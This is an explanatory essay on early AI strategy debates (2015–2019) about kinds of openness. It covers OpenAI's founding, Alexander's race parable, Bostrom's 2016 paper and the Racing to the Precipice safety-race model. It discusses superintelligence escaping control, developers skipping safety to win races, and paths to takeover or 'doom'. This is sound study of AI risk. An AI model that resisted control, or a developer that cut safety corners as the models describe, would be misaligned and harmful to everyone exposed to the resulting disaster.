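# Kinds of openness in early AI strategy writing, 2015–2019

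## Why AI strategists began to divide openness into kinds

Openness in artificial intelligence (AI) means sharing something about AI development outside the project that does the work. A laboratory can publish its papers, source code, training data or trained systems. It can also tell outsiders how it tests its systems for safety, what it expects them to do next, or what it is trying to achieve. AI strategy is the study of how laboratories, governments and others should act so that advanced AI turns out well. Between December 2015, when investors and engineers founded the research company OpenAI, and 2019, when OpenAI published its language model GPT-2 in stages, writers on AI strategy argued about whether such sharing makes the world safer. They first asked whether AI should be open, but within a few years they had replaced that question with a separate one for each thing a laboratory might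 share.

### The basic concepts

The dispute concerned machines much more capable than any that existed in 2015. A superintelligence, an AI system that outperforms humans at practically every intellectual task, would raise two problems. The control problem is the technical problem of designing an AI system that does what its designers intend. The political problem is how to get the people who gain power from advanced AI to use it for the common good. Solving one does not solve the other, since a dictator could own an obedient system and a well-meaning company could build one that it cannot control. Openness spreads the technology widely, which eases the political problem by weakening any single owner but worsens the control problem by increasing the number of people who might carelessly build something dangerous.

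The harm carelessness would do depends partly on how fast AI advances. In a fast or "hard" takeoff, AI goes from well below human ability to far above it so quickly that nobody has time to correct a mistake. In a slow takeoff, people see each generation of systems at work before the next arrives. Competition also matters, since it can create a race dynamic, in which developers accept more risk because caution could let a rival finish first.

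These worries led some strategists to a general policy called differential technological development, which means speeding up protective technology relative to dangerous technology. For AI, this would mean advancing knowledge of how to control systems faster than knowledge of how to make them powerful. A laboratory can help or hinder this policy, depending on what it publishes.

### OpenAI's case for spreading AI

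OpenAI's founders announced the non-profit company on 11 December 2015, with $1 billion in commitments from Elon Musk, Peter Thiel and other funders. The company wanted AI to be "an extension of individual human wills" and to be distributed broadly and evenly (OpenAI, 2015). It said it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish their work as papers, blog posts or code, and would share any patents with the world, but it made no promise about training data or trained models.

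OpenAI's announcement originally called for AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely", but the version now on OpenAI's site omits "safely". *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reproduced the original wording for the Future of Life Institute on the day of the announcement, and MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted it a day later. That wording made distribution conditional on safety, though OpenAI did not explain who would judge when the condition was met.

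In interviews the co-chairs, Musk and Sam Altman, dropped the condition and made a bolder argument. They told the journalist Steven Levy that they wanted many AIs rather than a few. Altman expected OpenAI's work to surpass human intelligence eventually, but "it will just be open source and useable by everyone". Levy asked whether this would empower a Dr. Evil. Altman replied that most humans are good and together contain the bad ones, and that many AIs would likewise stop the occasional bad actor. He argued that nothing could counteract a single AI vastly more powerful than the rest. Musk explained his reasoning the following September in an interview with Altman, *Elon Musk on How to Build the Future* (Altman, 2016). He said that democratising AI meant that no company or small set of individuals should control advanced AI. Even a benign owner worried him, because a dictator or an intelligence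 agency could steal the system.

This addresses the political problem, and it works if the defenders' systems arrive at about the same time as the attacker's and can stop his attacks. It does little to solve the control problem. Musk used that phrase in the 2016 interview, but his remedy was to connect human brains to AI through a fast interface, so that people would collectively be the AI and would not need to fear it as a dictator.

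### Alexander's reply

The essayist Scott Alexander answered on 17 December 2015 with *Should AI Be Open?*, a post on his blog Slate Star Codex that quotes the Levy interview at length. It opens with a parable in which well-meaning elites in the 1920s fear that one nation will monopolise the atomic bomb. They invent a bomb that anyone can make from car parts and send instructions to every household, but a small error in assembly blows up the hemisphere.

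Alexander then sets aside Dr. Evil and imagines a race between Dr. Good, who will test his AI for as long as safety requires, and Dr. Amoral, who wants only to finish first. Skipping the tests saves time, so Dr. Amoral wins any race on equal terms. Dr. Good can win only if the ablest researchers join him and give him a lead that he can use for testing. Open publication removes this lead, because Dr. Amoral can download Dr. Good's plans and switch the machine on while Dr. Good is still checking them. Alexander concludes that under full openness, the most careless person in the world determines how quickly AI is developed.

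He says explicitly that the conclusion needs two assumptions, the first of which is a hard takeoff. He argues that evolution took some twenty million years to get from cows to hominids with spears, and only tens of thousands more to get to people with nuclear weapons, so the differences in intelligence that matter in practice may lie within a narrow band. He also thinks that human intelligence ran into limits, such as the width of the birth canal, that don't apply to computers. Once researchers have a few basic principles, further progress might require only more hardware.

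The second assumption is that AI is hard to control. Computers do what their programmers wrote, which often differs from what the programmers meant. If Google's map software directs a driver off a cliff, Google can patch it, but a system more capable than its makers might resist the patch. If AI capabilities rose quickly, testing a machine with the intelligence of a cow would also reveal little about how its superhuman successor would behave.

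Alexander's view of openness depends on how these assumptions combine. If progress is slow and control is easy, he grants that OpenAI's plan makes sense, because it keeps anyone from gaining too much power by being the only one with AI. If progress is fast and control is easy, Alexander thinks the research should be kept from Dr. Evil, who becomes a real danger. The parable describes fast progress with difficult control. Alexander says little about slow progress with difficult control, where developers could learn from failures as they happened but could not easily recall a flawed program that thousands of people had already copied.

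The other half of the essay weighs, more briefly, the benefit that OpenAI hoped for. Alexander argues that a software monopoly did not make Microsoft a tyrant, that the poor would get AI too because copies of software cost almost nothing, and that governments break up or regulate companies that grow too strong. If an AI could overpower a government before it reacted, that would imply the same takeoff that undermines OpenAI's plan. He also thought that even rule by Google would be a much smaller evil than extinction. His case depends mostly on this last comparison, which holds only for a reader who gives extinction a substantial probability. His argument about governments is the weakest, since it assumes that they would remain able and willing to act against companies they depend on.

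### Hibbard's defence of transparency

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist who had helped launch a petition for transparency in AI, challenged the assumption about speed in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). He argued that the first human-level AI would need computing resources that only a few institutions possess. The winner of the race would already be using those resources fairly efficiently, leaving little room for explosive growth in either resources or efficiency. He also argued that intelligence depends on knowledge, which a system needs time to gather by interacting with the world. Finally, he noted that the number of connections per neuron rises as mammal brains grow, so adding neurons to an artificial brain may get harder with scale. Alexander, by contrast, had imagined that a programmer could reach superintelligence by adding a zero to the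 neuron count. Both men reasoned from animals, and neither offered measurements from AI systems.

Hibbard conceded that open source might help a Dr. Evil or a Dr. Amoral. He thought they could not hide, because their projects would use conspicuous amounts of hardware and interact with the world, and governments under pressure from a public hostile to secret AI would stop them. Later experience has tended to support him on hardware. OpenAI (2024) reports that it realised in early 2017 that artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system with human-level ability across the board) would take vast amounts of computing and billions of dollars a year. OpenAI was defending itself against a lawsuit by Musk over its departure from its founding aims, so it had a motive to stress the expense, but the claim fits Hibbard's view that few can compete.

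That picture is also a problem for Musk and Altman, because if only a few institutions can afford to run the most powerful systems, publishing the code does not give everyone equal power. Hibbard did not expect it to. He foresaw a few large AIs whose owners would use their intelligence to make money and spend the money on more intelligence. He most feared that these owners would use the AIs to manipulate the public through persuasion hidden in ordinary conversation. He wanted openness as a means of oversight, and his example was Volkswagen, which had used trade secrecy to misrepresent what its emissions software did. He also asked how anyone could know that Dr. Good was good if Dr. Good worked in secret. But this kind of oversight does not require open source, since an inspector could have caught Volkswagen by reading the code without publishing it.

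### Hoffman's charge that sharing creates competitors

The writer Ben Hoffman returned to the subject in *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, a post that had comments by April 2017. He begins with the idea behind differential technological development. People worried about superintelligence had called for work on aligning an AI's goals with human ones before anyone rushed to increase its power. In his view, OpenAI had taken money meant for that cause and spent it on capability research, meaning methods, code or models that help others build more powerful systems.

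He makes two charges against OpenAI. The first is that its existence makes it riskier for DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google owns, to stop and check its work. DeepMind could have done so while it had a comfortable lead. With a credible rival, each team trusts itself more than the other, so each has a reason to skip safety steps to get ahead, and each hurries more when it sees the other hurrying. The second charge is that by publishing its results, OpenAI makes it easier for further competitors to appear, some of whom may care less about safety than either laboratory.

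Readers of the post disputed the facts. Several large industrial research groups, including those at Facebook and Google, were older than OpenAI, so the field had never had only two competitors. Others thought that AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat a leading Go professional, did far more to stir up investment in Asia. One reader remarked that the argument hardly seemed to depend on openness. This is true of the first charge, since a secretive rival would also have narrowed DeepMind's lead, but the second charge does depend on openness. Hoffman himself limited the second charge. He thought it more likely than not that neither laboratory was working on anything highly relevant to superintelligence, in which case he regarded sharing results as a public good.

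### Sutskever's email

The public argument went on for years without a document that would have changed it. On 2 January 2016 Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, emailed Musk a link to Alexander's essay and warned that open-sourcing AI would not solve the safety problem and might increase the danger. An exhibit from the lawsuit, reproduced in Internal Tech Emails' *Demis Hassabis emails Elon Musk* (2026), identifies Hassabis as the sender. He had a commercial interest in a less open rival, but that does not make the warning wrong. Musk forwarded the email to his colleagues, and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, replied within the hour.

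The full reply appears in the compilation *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. Sutskever restated Alexander's reasoning as a conditional, without contesting it. If a hard takeoff occurs and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, he wrote, then open-sourcing everything helps someone unscrupulous with an overwhelming amount of hardware to build the unsafe kind. He concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it came closer to building AI. He said the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it exists, "but it's totally OK to not share the science". He added that sharing everything was still the right strategy for the short and possibly the medium term, for recruitment. Musk replied "Yup" five minutes later.

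OpenAI published the exchange on 5 March 2024 as evidence that Musk had never understood the mission to require open-sourcing AGI. The passage quoted in the body of its post stops just before the remark about recruitment. A short private message selected by a litigant is weak evidence of a company's policy, but other emails in the same archive are consistent with it. In June 2015 Altman expected an ongoing conversation about which work to open-source. In November he proposed bylaws requiring the board's consent to release "any technology that potentially compromises the safety of humanity". In March 2016 Greg Brockman, the chief technology officer, drafted a reply to a fact-checker at *Wired* who had asked whether OpenAI was giving away all its research. He wrote that this was the best approach for now, but that it might later be better not to share a dangerous technology immediately. He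 added that in all cases OpenAI would be "giving away all the benefits of all of our research".

Alexander ended his essay hoping that OpenAI had a process for deciding which results not to share too quickly. OpenAI's founders had already discussed one, while Altman was telling Levy that anything the group developed would be available to everyone.

Sharing benefits is a much weaker commitment than sharing science. A company can keep its papers, code and trained models to itself, run the system on its own machines and still claim to spread the benefits through cheap services or donated profits. This answers Alexander's objection, because Dr. Amoral would have nothing to download. But it also gives up most of Musk's original case, since the people who receive the benefits depend on the continued goodwill of whoever controls the system. OpenAI made a similar shift in its public language. It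 wrote about distributing AI in its 2015 announcement, but about distributing the benefits of AGI on a later, undated mission page, and it made the distinction stated policy in its 2018 Charter.

### One word, several proposals

The participants had been using "open" for proposals that differ both in what a developer hands over and in who receives it.

| Source | What is shared | With whom |
|---|---|---|
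| OpenAI's announcement, 2015 | Papers, blog posts, code and patents | Anyone |
| Altman, to Levy, 2015 | Everything the group develops | Everyone |
| Musk, 2016 | Control over advanced AI | Many people, so that no small group holds it |
| Alexander | Plans or programs complete enough to run | Anyone, including the most careless |
| Hibbard | What AI is used for and how it works | The public |
| Hoffman | Results of capability research | Rival developers |
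| Sutskever, 2016 | The benefits of a finished system | Everyone |

Several of the disagreements shrink when each party specifies what would be shared. Sutskever and Alexander do not disagree about sharing finished designs. Requiring companies to disclose what they use AI for would meet much of Hibbard's demand without giving Dr. Amoral a program to run. Hoffman's complaint about competitors applies to capability research, and he praised the safety research that some of OpenAI's staff were doing.

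The remaining questions are factual ones about which ingredient a would-be competitor lacks. In February 2016 Sutskever told Musk that nobody could yet build AI because the key ideas were missing, and that massive computing clusters mattered less. If he was right, published science was the most valuable thing a laboratory could give away. If hardware was the bottleneck, as OpenAI came to believe a year later, a paper would help only those who could afford the hardware to act on it, while a trained model would spare its recipients the cost of training. A single verdict on openness could not cover both cases. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* had shaped Alexander's argument, soon proposed dividing openness into kinds and judging each separately.

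## Bostrom's 2016 paper: a verdict for each kind of openness

Bostrom (2016) believed that *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* was the first academic attempt to work out how openness would affect the long-term future of AI. The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford University, which he directed, issued the paper as a technical report, and the journal *Global Policy* published a nearly identical version in May 2017. He thanked DeepMind's three founders, including Hassabis, among others, for comments and discussion. In August 2016, Krakovna called the paper thorough in *Clopen AI* and observed that AI safety researchers still disagreed about the right level of openness.

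Bostrom reasons from the economics of innovation and from assumptions about how a race to superintelligence would go. The paper contains no experiments and no data from AI laboratories, and he calls his conclusions tentative.

### What Bostrom counted as openness

Bostrom lists six things a project can be open about: science, source code, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals. Openness about capabilities includes telling outsiders what the project expects to achieve next, and openness about goals includes telling them its plans, values and governance.

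Bostrom describes openness as "a vector with multiple dimensions that each admits of degrees", meaning that a laboratory can be open to different degrees in different ways. In 2016, for instance, Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly presented their latest research at conferences but only sometimes released the accompanying code. Even the most open laboratory could go much further by putting webcams and microphones in its offices so that outsiders could follow research conversations and management meetings, or by hiring out its employees as consultants to other groups working on the same problems. Ideas also spread when staff and interns change jobs.

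For most of the paper, however, Bostrom uses "openness" more narrowly, to mean promptly releasing all relevant source code and software platforms and publishing freely about algorithms and scientific ideas. His main arguments for and against openness are therefore about science and code, and he turns to the other kinds mostly at the end.

### The near-term case

Bostrom splits the near-term question in two: whether openness speeds up AI, and whether faster AI is a good thing.

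Bostrom thinks releasing existing research freely lets more people benefit at almost no cost, because one person's use of an algorithm doesn't stop anyone else from using it. He expects the gain to be small, since so much AI research was already public.

New research is harder to judge, since somebody has to pay for it. Economists in the tradition of Joseph Schumpeter argue that temporary monopolies raise prices but give firms a reason to innovate. If a law or a professional norm made every developer publish, firms might invest less. But some incentives would survive. Firms do original research partly to keep up with others' work. An inventor also has a head start while competitors learn to copy the invention, and may own something else that the invention makes more valuable. A software company, for example, can give its program away and sell technical support. AI researchers also like to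 publish because it builds their reputations, so an open laboratory can hire the best of them more easily. Sutskever had given the same reason in his private email.

These considerations conflict, and Bostrom doesn't claim to know whether a general rule in favour of openness would help or hinder progress. He is more confident about a single laboratory that chooses to share more than is profitable, because its choice leaves other firms' incentives largely intact. His best guess is that such sharing speeds progress, particularly in theoretical work, though he cites a model by the economist Gilles Saint-Paul in which charitable research can displace so much commercial research that growth falls.

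He also expects faster progress to do more good than harm in the near term. Road accidents kill about 1.2 million people a year, and automated vehicles could eventually prevent most of those deaths. The harms he lists are autonomous weapons, surveillance, discrimination and lost jobs. He treats job losses as a continuation of earlier automation, which brought large gains in living standards after a painful transition. He would make exceptions for specific dangerous applications, such as the code for autonomous weapons, but basic research can rarely be divided into harmful and beneficial parts because the same learning algorithm can serve many purposes.

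Bostrom concludes that almost any increase in openness is desirable in the near term. He is also optimistic about the medium term, but acknowledges that this optimism rests largely on extrapolating from past technology and economic growth. Later advocates of open-source AI have found this part of the paper useful. A 2024 essay from Chatham House, a London policy institute, cites his favourable short- and medium-term verdict and his concern about monopoly, but omits his long-term argument that openness could make advanced AI more dangerous.

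### Faster development

Bostrom asks how openness would affect the control problem and the political problem in the long term. He says it may do so by speeding up AI development, making the race closer, or letting more outsiders engage with the work.

How much speed matters depends partly on whose interests count. Nearly 1% of the world's population dies each year, so someone who cares mainly about people alive today has a strong reason to want superintelligence soon if it would greatly reduce the death rate. Someone who gives future generations equal weight has more reason to worry about existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses its potential. On that view, a delay of some years matters little if it makes a catastrophe less likely.

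Faster progress also leaves less time to solve the control problem. Bostrom thinks safety researchers are likely to share most of their work in any case, so a general increase in openness would help capability research more than safety research, and safety would fall further behind. On the other hand, he notes that superintelligence might protect humanity from other dangers, such as nuclear war or engineered pathogens, in which case its earlier arrival would shorten the period of exposure to them.

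Bostrom gives the whole pathway little weight because he expects a marginal increase in openness to affect the speed of progress only modestly. That is plausible for one laboratory in a field that already publishes most of its work. It is less obviously true if the whole field changes its habits, and he had found the effect of such a change on speed ambiguous.

### A closer race

The second pathway accounts for most of the case against sharing science and code. When all developers have the same algorithms, or even the same code, they differ mainly in computing power and data. More of them can then build systems close to the state of the art, and the front-runner's lead shrinks.

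Bostrom offered rough figures for this in January 2017, in a talk at a conference on beneficial AI at Asilomar, California. The Future of Humanity Institute's notice confirms that he spoke about the role of openness. His slides, titled *Interactions Between the AI Control Problem and the Governance Problem*, suggested that the leader might be a couple of years ahead if developers shared little, and a few months ahead if they shared a lot. With maximal openness the lead would be zero. He put question marks after the first two figures and did not explain how he got them, so they are probably best read as illustrations.

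The lead matters because it is the time a developer can spend on safety and still finish first. Bostrom imagines that a control method takes six months to design, install and test once the rest of the AI works. A team with a two-year lead could do this and remain eighteen months ahead. If its lead were three months, a rival would catch up halfway through the work. The careful team might then lose its influence over later events to a rival that skips the work. More competitors make this more likely, because at least one of them would probably proceed without safeguards and because agreements to hold back are harder to reach among more parties.

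This argument resembles Alexander's race between Dr. Good and Dr. Amoral, but its assumptions are clearer. It assumes that researchers cannot do some of the safety work in advance, perhaps because the right control method depends on the details of the finished system. If they could finish that work beforehand, a small lead would do much less damage. It also assumes that a developer who comes second loses a great deal of influence, which is more likely if progress is fast near the end.

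Safety might also make a system less capable. Bostrom gives the example of a safe AI that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. In a close race, a developer that accepted this handicap would fall behind. A developer with a large lead might manage with the slower system until its researchers found a more efficient control method or it secured an agreement to keep unsafe systems from being launched. The lead would be valuable mainly as time for these efforts, because the safe system would need two years to do the computation an unsafe one does in about a week.

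In his slides, Bostrom condensed this argument into a diagram in which three suppositions, joined by "OR", lead to "doom". The suppositions are that safety requires significant extra work after the AI is complete, that it initially imposes a significant performance penalty, and that the "vulnerable world hypothesis" is true. According to this hypothesis, at some level of technology any small group of reasonably competent people could destroy the world, whatever everyone else did afterwards. The slide is much blunter than the paper, which concludes only that a closer race could increase existential risk. Rivals with equal capabilities might still agree to wait, and a hurried developer might be lucky.

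Altman and Musk had hoped that many AIs would keep one another in check. Bostrom replies that many AIs might not remain under human control or act in human interests. He notes that competition among modern humans did little to protect the other hominid species that once lived alongside them. AIs could also fail through their interactions, as simple trading algorithms did in the stock market's Flash Crash of 2010. If developers all build on the same published code, their systems may share the same flaw. Openness might therefore produce more developers but less variety among their systems, and Bostrom can't say which effect would be larger.

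This reply weakens the founders' case but doesn't fully answer it. Shared flaws in the software don't refute Altman's claim that good people with AI would outnumber a human villain. The vulnerable world hypothesis is a more direct objection, because outnumbering attackers doesn't help if attacking takes few resources and defending takes more than the defenders have.

### Who would gain power

The effects of a closer race on the political problem are less clear. Bostrom accepts Musk's point that a closer race would make a monopoly less likely. If nobody has a large lead, no small group can keep all the benefits of advanced AI, and more people's preferences may shape the future.

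However, a closer race would also make a singleton less likely. Bostrom uses this term for a world with a single coordinated decision-making agency at the highest level, which could be anything from a democratic world government to a dictatorship. Without one, he fears, humanity might be unable to contain a technology that favours attackers. If it became cheap to engineer a destructive microbe but very expensive to defend against it, one of many independent actors would eventually release it, deliberately or by accident. A divided world might also fail to protect digital minds. Their owners would have an incentive to keep copying them until each earned only enough to cover its running costs, and a country that passed laws for their welfare could lose the business to other countries.

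Openness makes both global coordination and rule by a small group less likely. A person can consistently want the first and fear the second, but the two are hard to separate in practice. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, suggest that it may be worth preferring paths that give some actor a decisive advantage. The actor could use it to stabilise the world in an emergency, for example by centralising control of a dangerous technology or monitoring people closely enough to stop its destructive use. Musk feared an actor with that much power.

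Whether openness helps today's powerful institutions depends on what developers lack. If anyone can use the best algorithms, computing power becomes more important. Computing power can be bought, and governments can control it to some extent, so influence over AI would tend to follow existing wealth and political power. But if good ideas are scarce, openness helps small groups, because they no longer have to discover everything themselves.

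Bostrom illustrates the second possibility with a small mathematical model in a note. Suppose that building an advanced AI requires *k* key ideas, and that each researcher comes up with any given idea at an average rate of *r* per year. The chance that a lone researcher still lacks a particular idea after *y* years is e^(−ry), so the chance of having found it is:

p = 1 − e^(−ry)

A group of *n* researchers who share their ideas with one another, but with nobody else, finds each idea *n* times as fast. Its chance of having a particular idea after *y* years is:

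q = 1 − e^(−rny)

The ideas arrive independently, so the lone researcher has all k with probability p^k and the group has them with probability q^k. The group is therefore (q/p)^k times as likely to succeed. Since q is larger than p, this advantage grows with every additional idea the project needs.

The note gives no numbers, but a simple example shows how strong the effect can be. If *r* is 0.02, one person would need fifty years on average to find a given idea. Over ten years, p is then about 0.18 for a lone researcher, and q is about 0.98 for a closed group of twenty.

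| Ideas needed | Lone researcher's chance | Closed group's chance | Group's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 98% | about 5 times |
| 2 | 3.3% | 96% | about 29 times |
| 3 | 0.6% | 95% | about 159 times |

If an AI needs three ideas and other researchers have already published two of them, everyone has only one left to find, as in the first row of the table. The lone researcher's chance rises about thirtyfold, from 0.6% to 18%, while the group's rises only from 95% to 98%. Publication therefore helps the lone researcher much more than the group, which would probably have found the ideas anyway.

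These figures measure the chance of succeeding within ten years, not the chance of succeeding first. If one idea is missing and everyone is looking for it, a group of twenty is twenty times as likely as one researcher to find it first. This is what Bostrom means when he writes that the odds of winning would scale roughly in line with a group's size. Any particular person working alone would still be unlikely to win, but there may be many such people. In a field with one group of twenty and a thousand independent researchers, the group would come first only about 2% of the time, so one of the independent researchers would almost certainly win.

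Openness could thus make it more likely that a small group takes control of the future, the outcome OpenAI's founders hoped it would prevent. This could happen only if computers were already powerful enough that developers lacked just one final idea, and if the first system then improved so quickly that its owner got far ahead. Bostrom calls the model too simple to be realistic. It leaves out hardware and treats all researchers as equally able. If a developer needs billions of dollars' worth of computing, as OpenAI had concluded by 2017, a lone researcher cannot compete even with free access to the ideas.

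In 2016 Bostrom did not know whether hardware or ideas would be the bottleneck, so he called the effect on existing powers ambiguous. He judged that the political effects of a closer race were probably negative overall from the standpoint of someone whose priority is reducing existential risk. People who care most about those now living might reasonably disagree, because a closer race makes it more likely that everyone gets some share of the wealth AI creates. If that wealth is enormous, going from nothing to a small share matters far more than going from a small share to a large one.

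### Wider engagement

The third pathway provides the main long-term argument for openness. If a laboratory keeps its systems secret, outside experts can't help make them safer. But Bostrom points out that secrecy also prevents those experts from helping to make the systems more powerful, so this alone does not favour openness.

He offers two reasons why safety might benefit more. First, developers can fool themselves more easily about whether a system is safe than about whether it works, because they get more objective feedback on its abilities. Outsiders who do not share their optimism could correct this bias. Second, outsiders have less to gain financially from making somebody else's system more powerful, so a larger fraction of their effort may go into safety.

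Both reasons are speculative, and Bostrom notes some complications. Outsiders might choose capability research because it is more fun or shows off their skills better. Letting outsiders into an exceptionally altruistic laboratory could also dilute its concern for safety. That is an argument for secrecy, but he warns that most groups will consider themselves exceptionally altruistic whether or not they are.

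Engagement also includes planning by governments and the public. If they know what AI can do and what developers expect next, they can prepare for it and direct money to the most urgent risks. A government that wanted to nationalise a project could also see more easily when and where to step in. Publishing code makes nationalisation harder, because it spreads the technology across many countries and leaves less for any one government to seize.

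This difference is a good reason to judge the kinds of openness separately. Bostrom observes that better planning requires information about projects' plans and capabilities, but not their technical details. A laboratory could provide much of this benefit without helping its rivals build anything. But he adds that, in a simple model of an AI race, developers are less careful when they know their rivals' capabilities.

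### The verdicts

After analysing the pathways, Bostrom goes through the kinds of openness individually.

| Kind | Near-term effect | Long-term effect | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science and source code | Existing techniques spread; research probably speeds up | Less chance of monopoly, but a closer race with less room for safety | Favourable early, risky near advanced AI |
| Data | Similar, with possible harm to users' privacy | Similar, though many data sets suit only one application | Much as for science and code |
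| Safety techniques | Positive | More people can work on the control problem | Good, if it reveals little else |
| Capabilities and expectations | Positive | Better planning and oversight, but possibly a more reckless race | Mixed |
| Goals, values and governance | Positive | More trust, and more support for projects with widely shared goals | Generally good |

Bostrom gives detailed near-term reasons only for science and code. The "positive" entries for the last three kinds come from his general conclusion that almost any openness is desirable in the near term.

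Bostrom is most confident about openness on safety techniques, which he calls "unambiguously good" as long as it doesn't spill over too much into other kinds of openness. He wants developers to share what they know about risks and control methods, and to let outsiders contribute to safety research where this doesn't disclose too much sensitive information.

Openness about goals should help projects that many people would like to succeed. It may also reduce the pressure to cut corners, since a developer has less reason to rush if it expects to benefit from a rival's success. Bostrom is most divided on openness about capabilities. His 2017 slides list the kinds of openness, with only "capability" in brackets.

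### Open early, closed late

Bostrom's verdict on open science and code depends on how far off advanced AI is. If it is still far off, he argues, anything a laboratory publishes today would probably have spread by the final stage of the race anyway, so publishing it now would not shorten the eventual leader's lead. A project could therefore publish for now, enjoy the near-term benefits, and switch to secrecy when the final stage approaches.

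Bostrom recommended the same course in his slides. Under the heading "What to do?", he wrote "openness for now", followed by preparations for a more collaborative approach later. Trusted leading groups would coordinate or pool their research, and could withhold science and algorithms until it was safe to share them. Sutskever had proposed much the same to Musk a year earlier.

Bostrom himself points out a serious drawback of the plan. One of the main reasons for favouring openness was to prevent a monopoly on the benefits of AI, but a laboratory that can stop sharing whenever it likes gives others no assurance that it will share at the end, when sharing matters most. He writes that reversible openness "cannot serve as a credible commitment to share the fruits of advanced AI". If the laboratory binds itself to stay open, its promise becomes believable, but it can no longer protect its lead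 for safety work.

Somebody also has to recognise when the final stage is approaching, and Bostrom proposes no test for this. A laboratory that waits too long will already have published what it should have withheld. Closing may also be difficult because, as he notes elsewhere in the paper, a culture of openness can become entrenched. He concedes in a note that if it is easier to go from closed to open than the reverse, starting out open could forfeit a valuable option.

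In his slides, Bostrom suggests a partial solution, a credible commitment to share benefits and influence while keeping the ability to withhold science. This separates sharing benefits and influence from sharing science, which OpenAI's founders had publicly presented together. In the paper, he had suggested that AI developers could back such a commitment by owning shares in one another, setting up joint ventures or pledging to collaborate. A developer that lost the race would then still profit from the winner's success.

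Bostrom returned to shared ownership much later, in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), which proposes that people and governments around the world should be able to buy shares in the companies that develop AGI. Shareholders would have legal rights to part of the profits and some say in how the companies are run, whether or not they could see any code. These rights are harder to withdraw than a policy of publishing papers, although governments could still expropriate the owners. Bostrom concedes that the opportunities to invest in 2025 were not enough to make America's rivals give up their own AGI projects. He thinks a stake in the profits might still make those projects smaller or less urgent, and could conceivably persuade rivals to step back if racing had clearly become extremely dangerous.

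### Trained models, and keeping the kinds apart

Bostrom's list omits an important item, the trained model. A modern AI system consists of code and a trained model, which is the set of numbers (called weights) that the system has learned from data. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the system without training it. The paper covers source code, platforms, algorithms and data, but it doesn't cover the release of trained models as a separate choice. The list in the slides adds training environments and benchmarks but also omits trained models.

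The omission matters because Bostrom expects that once algorithms and code are public, unequal access to computing power and data will still separate the developers in the race. Developers use much of both in training, so a laboratory that publishes its trained model gives away part of the advantage it would have kept by publishing only its code. Recipients could match the system's current abilities, though they would still need their own hardware to run it, and their own data and computing power to train a better one.

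Bostrom's argument for wider engagement also applies to trained models, because he wants outside researchers to be able to work with state-of-the-art systems, and a paper describing a system is a poor substitute for it. Releasing a trained model could help both safety research and competitors, so his verdicts on code and on safety techniques support opposite conclusions about whether to release one.

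A similar difficulty affects the kinds of openness he does list. Bostrom offers separate verdicts only "to the extent that" a laboratory can be open in one respect without revealing much in the others. This seems easy for some pairs, since a company can publish its goals and the names of its board members without disclosing an algorithm. Safety techniques are harder to isolate, as his argument about pausing suggests. That argument is most worrying if an adequate control method depends on the specifics of the system it controls, but then explaining the method to outsiders could require explaining much of the system.

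## Openness about capabilities: the Racing to the Precipice model

Critics of openness often conflate two claims. The first is that sharing capability research narrows the front-runner's lead, since rivals can copy its methods. The second is that sharing capability information, meaning facts about what a project's systems can do and what it expects next, can change how rivals behave even if the lead stays the same. For example, if a laboratory announces that its newest system can do most of a programmer's job, its rivals' systems get no better, but a rival that had thought itself far ahead may now skip some tests.

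*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives the main formal argument for the claim about behaviour. The Future of Humanity Institute issued it as an eight-page report, and the journal *AI & Society* published it in 2016. Bostrom cites it twice in his paper on openness, for his claim that openness brings more developers close to the state of the art and for his warning about capability information. The model supports only the warning. It takes the number of teams and their abilities as given, so it cannot show that openness changes either.

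### The rules of the race

"Racing to the Precipice" models several teams competing to build the first advanced AI. Each team's capability, *c*, is a random number between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. The losers never switch on an AI, so their precautions don't affect whether the winner's AI causes a disaster.

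A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever caused it. If a rival's AI succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The number µ measures how much capability matters compared with skipping safety precautions. Dropping every precaution adds 1 to a team's score. If µ is 0.5, that is enough for the weakest possible team to overtake a fully safe leader of any capability, but if µ is 4, it often is not.

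Armstrong and colleagues find the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices where no team can gain by changing only its own, under three conditions. With no information, teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own. With private information, each team knows only its own capability. With public information, every team knows every team's capability.

### Why a small lead permits little safety

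The public case is the easiest to work out for two teams. Let the leader be ahead by Δ and choose safety *s*. The follower can win only by choosing a safety level below s − Δ. If it goes just under that level, it wins and its AI succeeds with a probability of almost s − Δ, which is therefore its expected payoff. If it lets the leader win, it expects (1 − e)s. It undercuts the leader if:

s − Δ > (1 − e)s

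This simplifies to s > Δ/e. The leader can therefore be as safe as Δ/e without provoking the follower, up to the maximum of 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same result for any number of teams, with Δ as the gap between the top two.

| Lead, when e = 0.5 | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 or more | 1 | 0% |
| 0.30 | 0.6 | 40% |
| 0.05 | 0.1 | 90% |
| 0 | 0 | 100% |

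With a lead of 0.3, the follower's safety level is also 0.3. The two scores are then equal, and the leader wins because ties go to the leader in this model, but it would lose if its safety level were any higher.

The chance of disaster here depends only on the ratio of lead to enmity. Armstrong and colleagues list sharing technologies or discoveries as a way to build trust and so reduce enmity, but sharing discoveries also helps the follower catch up. If it halves the lead from 0.30 to 0.15, it must also halve enmity from 0.5 to 0.25 to keep the chance of disaster at 40%. The shared ownership that Bostrom later proposed would reduce enmity without changing the lead.

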